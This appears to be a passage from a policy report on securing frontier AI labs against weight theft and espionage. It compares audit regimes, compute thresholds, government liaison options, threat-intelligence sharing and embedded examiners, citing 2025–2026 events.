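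The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that their help doesn't mean they endorse all of it. Current and former security leaders from labs that have opposed mandated levels therefore helped describe the highest level, SL5, in detail. Helping with the draft is compatible with opposing a mandate because the draft leaves the important decisions to the lab. The lab sets the thresholds for which models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. A government that adopted the text as law would have to change both provisions.

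A legislature could probably assemble an SL3 requirement from existing documents within months. An SL4 requirement would run into the gaps that the RAND team found. The SL5 draft is preliminary and partial, and its hardest questions are still open.

### Who checks

For years, the health department relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patients' data. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon similarly let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some had no second login step and others were slow to deal with known flaws. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment to win a contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on how to oversee frontier AI, recommends a "trust but verify" approach, and these two cases support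 the need for verification.

The companies in both cases had signed statements that turned out to be wrong, though most were probably not lying. A manager may believe that every account has a second login step because he doesn't know that a contractor hurriedly set one up without it. Labs have the same problem. Anthropic found more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in 2026, and it could not have reported them on a questionnaire it answered honestly a year earlier.

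Outside checks can also miss security flaws. The payment-card industry uses automated scanners to look for weaknesses in companies' networks. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A lab that hired an auditor with bad tools would become more confident in its security without having fixed the flaws the auditor missed.

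In several of these regimes, and in two of RAND's proposals for AI, the company picks its own assessor from an approved list. For AI, this could discourage assessors from failing a lab, because they might lose its business and have few other frontier labs to work for. A regulator could instead assign assessors to labs and charge the labs for the work. The arrangement would still need to protect assessors from lawsuits and bar them from taking a job at a lab soon after assessing it.

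Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits examine a system at one moment, while AI systems change constantly, and they call for automatic logging at every point where data moves. An annual audit of a lab could be out of date within weeks if the lab opens a new data center or gives a new AI agent access to its code. Continuous logs would let an inspector review events from months earlier.

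### What happens to a company that fails

Regulators seldom use their heaviest penalties. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, a company that fails an audit usually gets a list of problems and a deadline, and only serious or repeated failures lead to punishment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a plant's license, and the cloud program can stop a company from selling to agencies. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison.

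Publicity is an easier penalty to impose. The health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a public website that the industry calls the "wall of shame". This works less well for AI security, because a notice that a lab has weak controls on copying its weights would attract thieves. The regulator would have to wait until the lab had fixed the problem, and by then the notice would be less embarrassing.

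### Four ways to put the parts together

Mitch and colleagues combine these parts into three sample regimes for AI, named SAFE-AI, SecureAI and FASSO, and a looser fourth option without any regime.

| | Law (SAFE-AI) | Authorization for federal use (SecureAI) | Industry certification (FASSO) | Voluntary collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Every developer, with duties that rise with training compute | Developers whose models agencies use | Developers that choose to join | Nobody |
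| Who runs it | An expanded CAISI, under a five-member board | The federal cloud program | Committees of labs and security experts | Agencies and labs together |
| Security it aims for | SL3 minimum, up to SL4 for the riskiest models | From SL1 to SL5, depending on the data | Whatever members agree | None set |
| Who checks | Government inspectors | An approved assessor that the lab chooses | An approved outside auditor | The lab |
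| Heaviest penalty | A halt to training or release | Loss of authorization | Loss of the certificate, and publicity | None |
| The RAND team's rating for security | High | Medium | Medium to low | Low |
| The RAND team's rating for sparing industry | Low | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are the team's judgments, not measurements. They depend heavily on who has to take part, which is reasonable because even an excellent standard does nothing to secure a lab that doesn't participate.

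The three regimes would treat the same failure differently. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its security plan says that 20 people can copy the full weights and that each copy needs a second person's approval. An audit finds that 45 people can copy the weights, and that somebody has switched off the approval requirement on a backup cluster.

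#### Under the law

The lab would have registered its training run, which would be in the top tier because it used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have assessed its own weaknesses and written a security plan, which the agency would have approved. After the failed audit, the agency would issue a corrective action plan. The lab might get 30 days to restore the second approval, because that problem is critical, and 90 days to fix the less urgent ones, with a progress call every month. If it met the deadlines, it would pay no penalty.

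If the lab also discovered that someone had used the backup cluster to steal a copy, it would have 72 hours to report the theft. California's current law might never require that report.

Suppose the engineers who should fix the cluster are busy with a release and miss the deadline. Repeatedly failing to install core protections could cost the lab $500,000 to $10 million. If the agency found systemic failure or willful neglect, the fine would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. That daily increase would matter to the lab because it is close to the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, about $4.8 million a day.

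But the design caps total fines, at 2 percent of annual revenue in the team's example. This lab would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days, and further delay would add no more fines. The cap is also lower than the $320 million that the imaginary lab in the earlier spending example would lose by buying the amount of security that would suit everyone. Fines alone might therefore not be enough, and the agency would have to rely on its power to halt training as well, with legal limits to keep officials from abusing it.

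#### Under federal authorization

Here the government deals with the lab only as a supplier. If police agencies used its model, the lab would need a moderate authorization, which the RAND team equates with SL4. The assessor that found the problem would report it, and the program office could demand a plan to fix it, suspend the lab from new federal work or withdraw its authorization.

The lab could also stop selling to the government. If agencies brought in 2 percent of its revenue, it would lose $200 million a year and could leave the backup cluster as it was. A lab that never sold to the government would face no requirement, even if it had the best model. The White House could set up this regime without Congress. The regime would probably start sooner than a law, but it gives the government the least influence over labs that don't need its money.

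The top tier would also be difficult to apply, because a model that handles secret data would need protection equivalent to SL5. The tiers are defined by what could happen if somebody tampered with the model during development, so SL5 would have to cover the research environment, where nobody can yet achieve it. Agencies that already use AI for classified work would have to stop, grant exceptions or bypass the program, as some did with cloud services.

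#### Under industry certification

The auditor would report to a consortium committee, which would tell the lab to fix its cluster. The lab could appeal to a neutral panel. If the lab did nothing, it would lose its certificate, and the consortium would publish a summary of the reasons.

Some committee members would work for competitors of the lab under review. They would know the subject better than most officials, but they would also learn the lab's weaknesses and help decide whether it kept its certificate. They might be too harsh because the lab was a rival, or too lenient because their own lab's audit was next. It would help if independent security experts decided individual cases and the labs' staff only helped write the rules.

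A lab's biggest incentive to stay is its reputation, but its customers have little reason to care about a certificate for guarding weights. Mitch and colleagues expect few labs to join, and expect the rules to be kept lenient to attract them. They argue that industry regimes for the grid and payment cards ultimately relied on powers granted by government. This is clearly true of the grid, but card companies can also enforce their rules through contracts, because shops must agree to the rules to accept cards. Cloud companies could similarly require a certificate from labs that rent their computers before they store a copy of the labs' weights. A law could also make the certificate worth having by giving certified labs some protection from lawsuits when a customer misuses a model.

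#### Without a regime

The fourth option leaves every decision to the labs. Government would help write standards, share warnings about threats, and offer its own specialists to test defenses and vet staff. The RAND team expects uneven results, since the labs that most need help may not ask for it.

Of the four options, this is the closest to current policy. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the United States will stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. The White House Accord also includes outside auditors, as the certification option does, but gives them no common security standard to apply.

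Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one regime over the others. They say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one thinks AI could become and how far one trusts the market to produce good security. Someone who fears a catastrophe should prefer the law, and someone with milder worries could accept certification or collaboration. The regimes can also build on each other, because all three need a written standard and people who can audit against it. An agency could begin by applying the standard to federal purchases, find out which rules don't work, and have a tested text ready if Congress decided to make it binding. The electricity sector took forty years to go from a first blackout to a law, which is too slow for AI.

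### Does training compute measure the risk?

The proposed law would base a developer's security requirements on the number of operations used to train its model. Above 10²⁶ operations, the developer would need defenses against attacks by states, regular inspections and government break-in tests. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would need a yearly audit and a plan to meet the minimum standard. Below 10²³, it would have to register its models, meet the minimum standard and certify its own compliance. These thresholds are illustrative.

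The top threshold is sensible, but the lower two would cover far too many people. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A lab with 100,000 such chips, which only a very rich company can afford, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A start-up with 1,000 chips would reach 10²³ operations in about three days and then face yearly audits and a minimum standard close to SL3, although few spies would try to steal its model. The lowest tier has no lower limit, so read literally, it would cover a student's class project.

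A security rule based on training compute lets a lab prepare its defenses before there is a model to steal, because the lab knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and by then an intruder may already have a copy. A lab also can't easily hide a large training run from the company that rents it the chips.

Compute becomes a worse measure of danger every year because training keeps getting more efficient. At RAND's estimated rate, a competitor could match the imaginary lab's model within two years while staying in the middle tier and protecting the model only to the minimum standard. The board that runs the regime could lower the threshold, but each reduction would put more companies above it.

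How the threshold should change over time depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop foreign intelligence services from taking the world's best model, the threshold can stay high or even rise, because last year's model is no longer the best. If the aim is to keep criminals from getting a model that can help make biological weapons, the threshold has to fall, because such a model is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to train.

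A lab can also get around the count unintentionally. It might train a large model and then use that model's answers to train a much smaller one that is nearly as good, with perhaps a hundredth of the compute. The smaller model would fall into the middle tier, and its smaller file would be easier to steal. The rule could count the large model's training toward the small one. The regulator would also have to decide whether later rounds of training count. A lab that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the regulator added them together.

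Training compute doesn't measure the value of a lab's algorithmic secrets. A small lab with an unusually efficient training method might never come near 10²⁶ operations, yet its method could be worth more to a foreign program than a larger company's weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a wider debate over whether AI rules should apply to models or to the ways people use them. Rules about use make sense for many harms, such as a bank using AI to reject loan applicants unfairly. They do little about theft, because a foreign intelligence service that has stolen a model won't obey them. A security rule therefore has to apply to whoever holds the model before it is stolen.

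The regulator could therefore use planned compute to decide who must register and build strong defenses before training, then adjust the required level based on tests of the finished model. A model that proved weak could move to a lower tier within weeks. If a model proved more dangerous than expected, it would need better protection immediately, but buildings and special hardware take years. A lab planning a very large run should prepare for the higher level from the start.

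## What would a government liaison to the labs do?

A government liaison is a named agency, office or person through whom a lab and the government exchange warnings, requests and advice. A lab needs some idea of who wants to get in to choose its defenses, and intelligence agencies often know more about that than the lab does. The lab also sees things the agencies don't, such as odd logins, suspicious job applicants and customers who behave like competitors. A liaison is one of the few security proposals that labs have requested. OpenAI, which opposed California's security rules in 2024, asked the White House for a single point of contact a year later.

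### Too many contacts, too little news

Mitch and colleagues heard that AI companies had too many agency contacts and that some of the information in government warnings was irrelevant or impossible to act on. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Pentagon each run a program for sharing threat information with private companies. An engineer who finds strange traffic leaving a training cluster could reasonably call any of the four.

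One industry expert told the RAND team that officials send too many technical details that companies can get for themselves and too few assessments that would help an executive make decisions. Older research on other industries, also cited by the team, found official messages too complex or too numerous to be useful in time. The evidence about AI labs in particular is thin because it comes from a handful of conversations in early 2025.

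The June 2026 confrontation over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is better evidence. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls it a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. Amazon's chief executive passed the company's warning to the government, and Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take the models down. A liaison office with technical staff could have checked Amazon's finding and called Anthropic's security team the same day. Officials might still have pulled the models, but they and Anthropic would have been arguing about the same facts.

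### What a useful warning contains

Security specialists sort threat information into three kinds, according to how long it stays useful and who can use it.

Strategic intelligence is about intentions and trends. A chief executive might learn from it whether a particular foreign service wants the lab's weights or its training methods, and how much that service is prepared to spend. The lab can't work this out from its own logs, yet whether SL4 is worth the money depends largely on it.

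Operational intelligence describes a hacking campaign and its methods, so a security manager can change procedures in response. In 2023, for example, several agencies warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure. The group used tools already on its victims' networks, so a company that looked only for malicious software would have missed it.

Tactical intelligence consists of details such as the web address an attacker is currently using. A security team can block the address in minutes, but the attacker can move to another next week.

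The government's advantage is largest in strategic intelligence and smallest in tactical details, which labs can buy from security companies. If the RAND team's interviewee is right, agencies have been sending labs the tactical kind. A liaison can only pass on what somebody has collected, so Mitch and colleagues suggest reviewing where threats to AI labs rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what American spy agencies look for.

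Companies also hold information that the agencies need. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. An AI lab that hires remotely would want to know how Amazon identified them.

### CAISI, CISA or the NSA?

Mitch and colleagues recommend that one federal agency take the lead in dealing with the labs. They discuss three candidates without choosing between them.

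| | CAISI | CISA | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows best | How frontier models behave | How companies defend networks and recover from break-ins | How foreign states spy |
| Access to intelligence | Depends on other agencies | Depends mostly on other agencies | Collects its own |
| Staff | Small | Larger, but with cuts in 2025 | By far the largest |
| Existing ties to AI companies | Testing agreements with labs | Joint exercises and a guide to sharing information about AI incidents | A center for AI security, and a part in federal model testing |
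| Why a lab might be wary | Its parent department ordered Fable offline | It may lack the people to help | It also breaks codes, and it belongs to the Pentagon |

The labs know CAISI better than they know any other agency, and its staff would understand a report about a model behaving strangely faster than anyone else in government. But the staff specialize in testing models, so CAISI would have to ask another agency for help if the problem were an engineer with an unexplained second income.

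The NSA could answer many of a lab's questions with information it already has. It set up its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to help defense contractors, and offers them threat intelligence and break-in tests. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of models, though the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which has labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the NSA served as liaison, Anthropic would have to describe its security weaknesses to a branch of the department it is fighting in court.

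CISA has years of experience persuading companies to report problems voluntarily. Through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, companies send CISA unclassified information about incidents, and CISA analyzes it, removes the names and passes it on. But CISA lost some of its defense-testing specialists in the budget cuts of early 2025. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

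None of the three would handle a case of a bribed researcher on its own. The FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States and can interview or arrest suspects. A liaison office without an FBI officer would therefore be weak against insiders, who have caused several of the known losses.

A reasonable arrangement would be a small office at CISA, staffed around the clock, with NSA and FBI officers working in it and somebody at CAISI on call for questions about models. The labs would then confide in an agency that doesn't break codes, buy weapons or license exports. The drawback is an extra step between the people who collect the intelligence and the people who need it, so the NSA and FBI officers should sit in the same room and have authority to release information.

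Adding more organizations without a lead agency would make the original problem worse. A lab that followed all the advice from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, would have five contacts. CSET gives sensible reasons for involving the NSA, CAISI, CISA's collaborative and an industry association, and it raises the possibility of another body for sharing information.

### One warning from start to finish

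Suppose NSA analysts intercept messages showing that a foreign service is sending fake job offers to the engineers who run a lab's training cluster. Each offer comes with a file that gives the sender control of the engineer's computer. Mitch and colleagues sketch how a warning about such a campaign could travel. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Nobody has prepared | Everyone has prepared |
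|---|---|---|
| Analysts recognize the target as an AI lab and write a report | 3 days | 1 day |
| The agency approves a version it can share | 6 days | 1 day |
| The warning reaches the right person at the lab | 2 days | 1 hour |
| The lab searches its logs and locks the attacker out | 3 days | 1 day |
| Total | 14 days | About 3 days |

The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 needed less than 72 hours. A warning that takes two weeks would have reached OpenAI long after an equally skilled malicious group had stolen the code, and even one that takes three days might be too slow.

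The second step usually has the most potential for delay, because the agency has to protect its source. The original report may reveal that the NSA can read a certain foreign intelligence officer's messages. The shareable version is called a tearline, because it once sat below a line where a reader could tear the page. It might say only that engineers at AI labs are receiving fake job offers from three listed web addresses. Somebody has to make sure the officer's service couldn't work out from the wording how the Americans knew. If only two of its officers had discussed a particular lab, even naming that lab could give the source away.

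Official warnings are often vague because analysts remove details to protect the source, and each detail removed makes the warning less useful. An agency can speed up the process by deciding in advance what it will normally release, such as addresses and file names, and reviewing only the exceptions.

#### Sending the full report

The other route is to show the whole report to a lab employee with a security clearance, who would learn who the attacker is and how sure the analysts are. But getting a clearance often takes many months, and the employee has to read the most sensitive material in a specially protected room. Google already handles classified information, while newer labs may lack the rooms and cleared staff.

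A cleared employee can't tell uncleared colleagues what is in the report. Imagine that the lab's security chief learns in the protected room that a foreign service controls an engineer's account. The person on duty who can shut the account is a Canadian without a clearance, so the chief has to order the shutdown without explaining why. Unless the company has rehearsed this, the person on duty may reasonably ask for a second opinion before interrupting a training run that costs $200,000 an hour.

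Clearances also give the government some influence over the lab, since officials can revoke them. A tearline is better for most warnings, but a few cleared people at each lab would still be worth having for strategic briefings, which lose most of their value when an agency removes the reasons for its conclusions.

#### Getting an answer back

In the RAND sketch, each lab then tells the lead agency what it found, even if it found nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the labs' names and sends the result to the intelligence agencies. They can give more detail to the labs that found traces of the attacker. Negative answers narrow the search. If four of six labs find nothing, analysts can ask what the other two have in common.

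A lab's lawyers may delay its reply to the liaison because sharing technical details could lead to a lawsuit from a customer whose data was involved, or to an antitrust complaint if competitors see the details. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies against both when they share signs of an attack in the ways it allows. It also limits agencies' use of what a company shares to take action against that company.

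Congress wrote the law to expire in September 2025. It let the protection lapse that October and revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. Protection that can disappear with a budget deadline gives a lab's lawyers little reassurance, and in December 2026 a lab should check that the law is in force before relying on it. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the law applies to AI labs and covers weaknesses specific to AI. For example, it isn't obvious that a pattern of questions designed to copy a model's reasoning counts as a sign of an attack.

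### Pooling what the labs see

Companies can see the full extent of some campaigns only by sharing information. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American models. By the agencies' account, the companies had drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers and switched routes automatically when one was blocked, so each American lab saw only part of the campaign.

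This joint advisory, published in September 2026, is the best public example of the government giving labs operational intelligence. The agencies advise labs to watch for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and for subscriptions with far more activity than one customer could generate. They also suggest slightly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would spoil the copy but could also mislead an honest customer the lab had wrongly suspected. Finally, they recommend that labs, cloud companies and resellers share intelligence with one another.

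The advisory was late, though. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek copying its models this way. Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The errors don't undermine the main accusation, but a security team that used those dates to search its records would look in the wrong months.

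An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), an industry body through which companies share news of threats, could spread such warnings faster. Banks, utilities and technology companies already have them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one for AI. Mitch and colleagues think it could begin as a special group within the technology industry's existing ISAC, with a looser body for suppliers such as chipmakers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs, already does some of this work under an agreement, announced in March 2025, for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

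Labs may hesitate to report their worst breaches to an ISAC because the other members are their competitors. Removing names helps hide the victim in an industry with hundreds of banks, but it does little when there are six members. If a report mentions the theft of training methods for a model with unusual features, the other members will know which lab it came from. An ISAC for labs would probably work well for sharing information about attacks that all of them face, such as distillation and fake job applicants, but badly for embarrassing breaches at one lab.

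It could also send its members too many warnings. Suppose a lab gets 200 alerts a week and each takes two hours to check. That is 400 hours of work, enough for ten full-time staff. If one alert in a thousand reveals a real intruder, they will find one about every five weeks, and they may have stopped reading carefully by then. In a 2019 survey that the RAND team cites, only 17 percent of respondents at organizations that used threat intelligence named an ISAC or similar body as their main source of it, and a similarly small share named government programs.

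The RAND team advises asking the labs what they want before building anything, since the federal government has already set up several platforms that few companies used. A liaison can help with overload by sending less. An office that forwarded ten relevant warnings a month would be more useful than one that forwarded everything it received to avoid blame for leaving something out.

### A fusion center

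A fusion center goes further than an ISAC by putting analysts from several agencies, and sometimes people from industry, in one place to combine what they know. Hersman wants one for AI threats and cites a similar proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

A government liaison would help labs and the government compare information that neither can interpret alone. For example, a lab might notice that two job applicants list the same small foreign research institute but see no reason for concern. An intelligence analyst might know that the institute is a cover for a military unit but not that its staff are applying to AI labs.

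Hersman worries mainly about people misusing powerful models, especially to make biological weapons, a field with no established channel between companies and government. A center built around that concern could spend most of its time on misuse by customers and little on model theft. The two problems still overlap a lot, because a state that wants to misuse a model unobserved has a good reason to steal it.

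Earlier fusion centers have a mixed record at best. After the September 11 attacks, the federal government helped pay for dozens of state and local centers, but a 2012 Senate investigation found that much of the intelligence they sent to Washington was late or useless. Many had money and offices but no clear question to answer. An AI center could start with a narrower task, such as identifying which foreign intelligence services are recruiting at the labs.

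The liaison's office would also become a target, like any office that collects the labs' security plans. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

### The cryptography warning

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had told the US government first. They are withholding their methods and haven't named the affected algorithms. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that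 American officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery.

This warning is the strongest evidence so far that labs and governments can handle a dangerous secret together. No security law required the companies to give it, and officials had time to start protecting their own systems before criminals knew there was anything to look for. But the warning was about a danger to other people, and a lab has less reason to report a theft promptly when the news will embarrass it.

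Cooperation soon became more contentious. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026), a Reuters story, describes earlier reports that the labs had paused cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. According to those reports, the agency was considering several rules:

- Researchers would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work that uses AI.
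- Labs would limit how far ordinary customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding.

The NSA responded on December 8 that it was working with the labs to defend against foreign intelligence services, which it said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". But it didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe it wasn't slowing technology down.

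The statement confirms that the NSA is helping to defend the labs. It doesn't say which labs the agency helps or how, and it gives no example of an attack the agency stopped, so outsiders can't judge whether the help is effective.

The reported rules also show why a lab might not want the NSA as its only contact. The agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that a lab reports is useful to it until someone fixes it, and a right to the first look could let it delay the fix. A lab would be safer reporting to an office that had to consult the agencies responsible for protecting the public and decide by a deadline.

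The NSA still has a reasonable case for some control. The methods behind these discoveries are unusually dangerous algorithmic secrets, and the main idea might be short enough for an employee to remember. Requiring clearances for the few researchers who know the methods would be easier to justify than requiring them for a whole lab. But foreign researchers among them would lose their work, even though they may have made the discovery.

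### Examiners with a desk in the lab

Everyone discussed so far relies on what a lab chooses to tell them, but a resident examiner, an outside inspector stationed inside the company, can check directly. If the liaison warns of an attack on cluster engineers, the examiner can see the next morning whether the lab has changed those engineers' access.

Federal bank examiners work full time inside the largest American banks. They read internal documents and question managers, and they can require banks to fix problems. Their findings are mostly confidential, partly because publishing a bank's weaknesses could cause customers to withdraw their money. The same confidentiality would suit AI labs.

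Having examiners doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency places staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. They have influence because the contract lets the Pentagon refuse a faulty missile. An inspector at an AI lab would have no such influence over a model that the lab sells to the public, unless a law provided it.

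*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan published in November, draws on both examples and on government inspectors at nuclear plants. It would embed teams of federal examiners, with full access to models and buildings, at the companies developing the most advanced models. The examiners would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies would first have six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires.

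The document names no author, so it is hard to tell how much political support the plan has. The plan addresses the fear that officials will use security powers to control a company by keeping the examiners' work "strictly focused on national security", which excludes content moderation and business decisions. Given what happened to Anthropic in 2026, that limit would offer little protection unless courts enforced it.

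The plan is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The penalties it details are for companies that hide risks in AI sold for military and intelligence work. Examiners at a lab that sells only to the public might see that its weights were badly guarded but have no stated power to make it improve. Six months is also very optimistic for producing a set of hazard levels, given how long NIST has spent on its AI overlays, which are still unfinished.

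#### The evaluators already inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have let in another kind of outsider. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

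OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators work at the company's invitation and can't order it to change anything. If the company ignores them, they can publish their findings, which bank examiners generally can't do. Their expertise is also mostly in how models behave, not in network security.

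Evaluators' freedom to publish is also weakest on security. A lab has a good reason to redact details of an unfixed hole in its network, but an outsider can't tell that redaction from one that only spares the lab embarrassment. Evaluators should at least be free to say that the lab made cuts and whether the cuts changed the conclusions. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for "full editorial control" and openness about the terms of access. It also says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs or accept payment that depends on what they find.

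*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. The letter asks each company to bring in several organizations with different views, which would help with this dispute. Federal examiners would escape the accusation of ties to effective altruism but face others, particularly from labs that think the administration treats them unfairly.

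Each outsider with employee-like access is also another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Six people are a small addition to a lab with thousands of staff, but an examiner who moved between labs would know the weaknesses of several. Examiners should go through the same screening as employees who can access the model weights. Most examiners don't need to be able to copy a model to check how the lab protects it.

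Examiners may also become too friendly with the lab's staff, because they eat lunch with them, depend on them for explanations and could earn far more by joining the lab. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. AI labs change so quickly that two or three years might be a better limit, though shorter stays would mean that more people know several labs' secrets.

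### Helping and punishing

A liaison's job gets harder if the same office can punish the labs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require AI developers, among others, to "secure the systems they control". Someone would have to enforce any such requirement.

Suppose a lab discovers that an intruder has copied part of a model's weights. If the liaison can only help, the lab's security chief will probably call right away, and the NSA may recognize the intruder's methods before the intruder copies the rest. But if the liaison can also fine the lab or stop its next training run, the chief will call the lawyers first, and they may spend a day deciding what to admit.

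Completely separating assistance from enforcement also has a drawback. The officials who help a lab might learn that it has ignored the same weakness for a year, while those who could enforce a fix know nothing about it. The lab would get free government help and have no reason to fix the weakness.

Aviation has a workable compromise. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish them, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names from the reports and warns other pilots about the danger.

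A similar rule for AI would suit a liaison office at CISA, with a different agency handling enforcement. If a lab reported a break-in within, say, 72 hours, the government couldn't fine it based on that report. Concealing a break-in would leave a lab with no protection. The liaison would also keep a dated record of every specific warning it sent and how the lab said it had responded. If a theft followed, a court could use that record to see whether the lab had ignored the warning or the government had sent it too late.

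## What protection needs government help to build?

A lab can buy or set up most of the measures RAND lists for security levels 1 to 3 (SL1 to SL3) by itself. At SL4, it starts to need protections that no company sells or that only a government is allowed to provide. This need is greater at SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Chip security is one example. The Institute for Progress (IFP) told the White House in 2025 that Nvidia's newest chips could keep data encrypted during use across one rack of servers, but not robustly enough to cover a whole cluster. Leading chips were also very vulnerable to physical tampering, and they leak information through electromagnetic signals. The US government has technology to counter both problems but has been unwilling to share some of it.

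Other gaps are legal. A lab can call a job applicant's former employers, but it can't search intelligence files. RAND's list of ways to get at model weights includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and a lab can't fight off an army. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* notes that Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In the United States, a company generally can't legally shoot down a drone, even over its own roof.

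Labs have been trying to hire the expertise they lack. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from American intelligence agencies. A former CIA officer knows how foreign intelligence services approach engineers, but can't bring the agency's secret hacking tools or sources to a lab.

The government's record is a reason for caution. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

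### Nevo's sprint

Nevo's 2025 plan for government help is the most complete. Under it, the White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year effort by about half a dozen departments and agencies to develop everything a lab would need for SL5. The plan mostly lists tasks for government, so the last column of this table shows what those tasks imply for a lab.

| Area | Who would do what | What a lab would do |
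|---|---|---|
| Software | The NSA and CISA pass on techniques for auditing code; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops tools that rewrite insecure software and prove it correct | Audit its own code and everything the code depends on, then replace the weak parts |
| Hardware | DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund chips that resist tampering; CISA or CAISI runs test sites; the Commerce Department traces where components come from | Help design the chips, disclose its suppliers and buy from trusted ones |
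| Personnel | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency design screening; CISA and CAISI advise on access controls | Screen people with sensitive access and report threats against them |
| Facilities | CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department study a secure data center; one of the two departments then builds it | Help with the design and move its most sensitive models there |
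| Joint operations | The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack labs as a test; intelligence agencies report on threats | Let the attackers in and quickly fix what they find |

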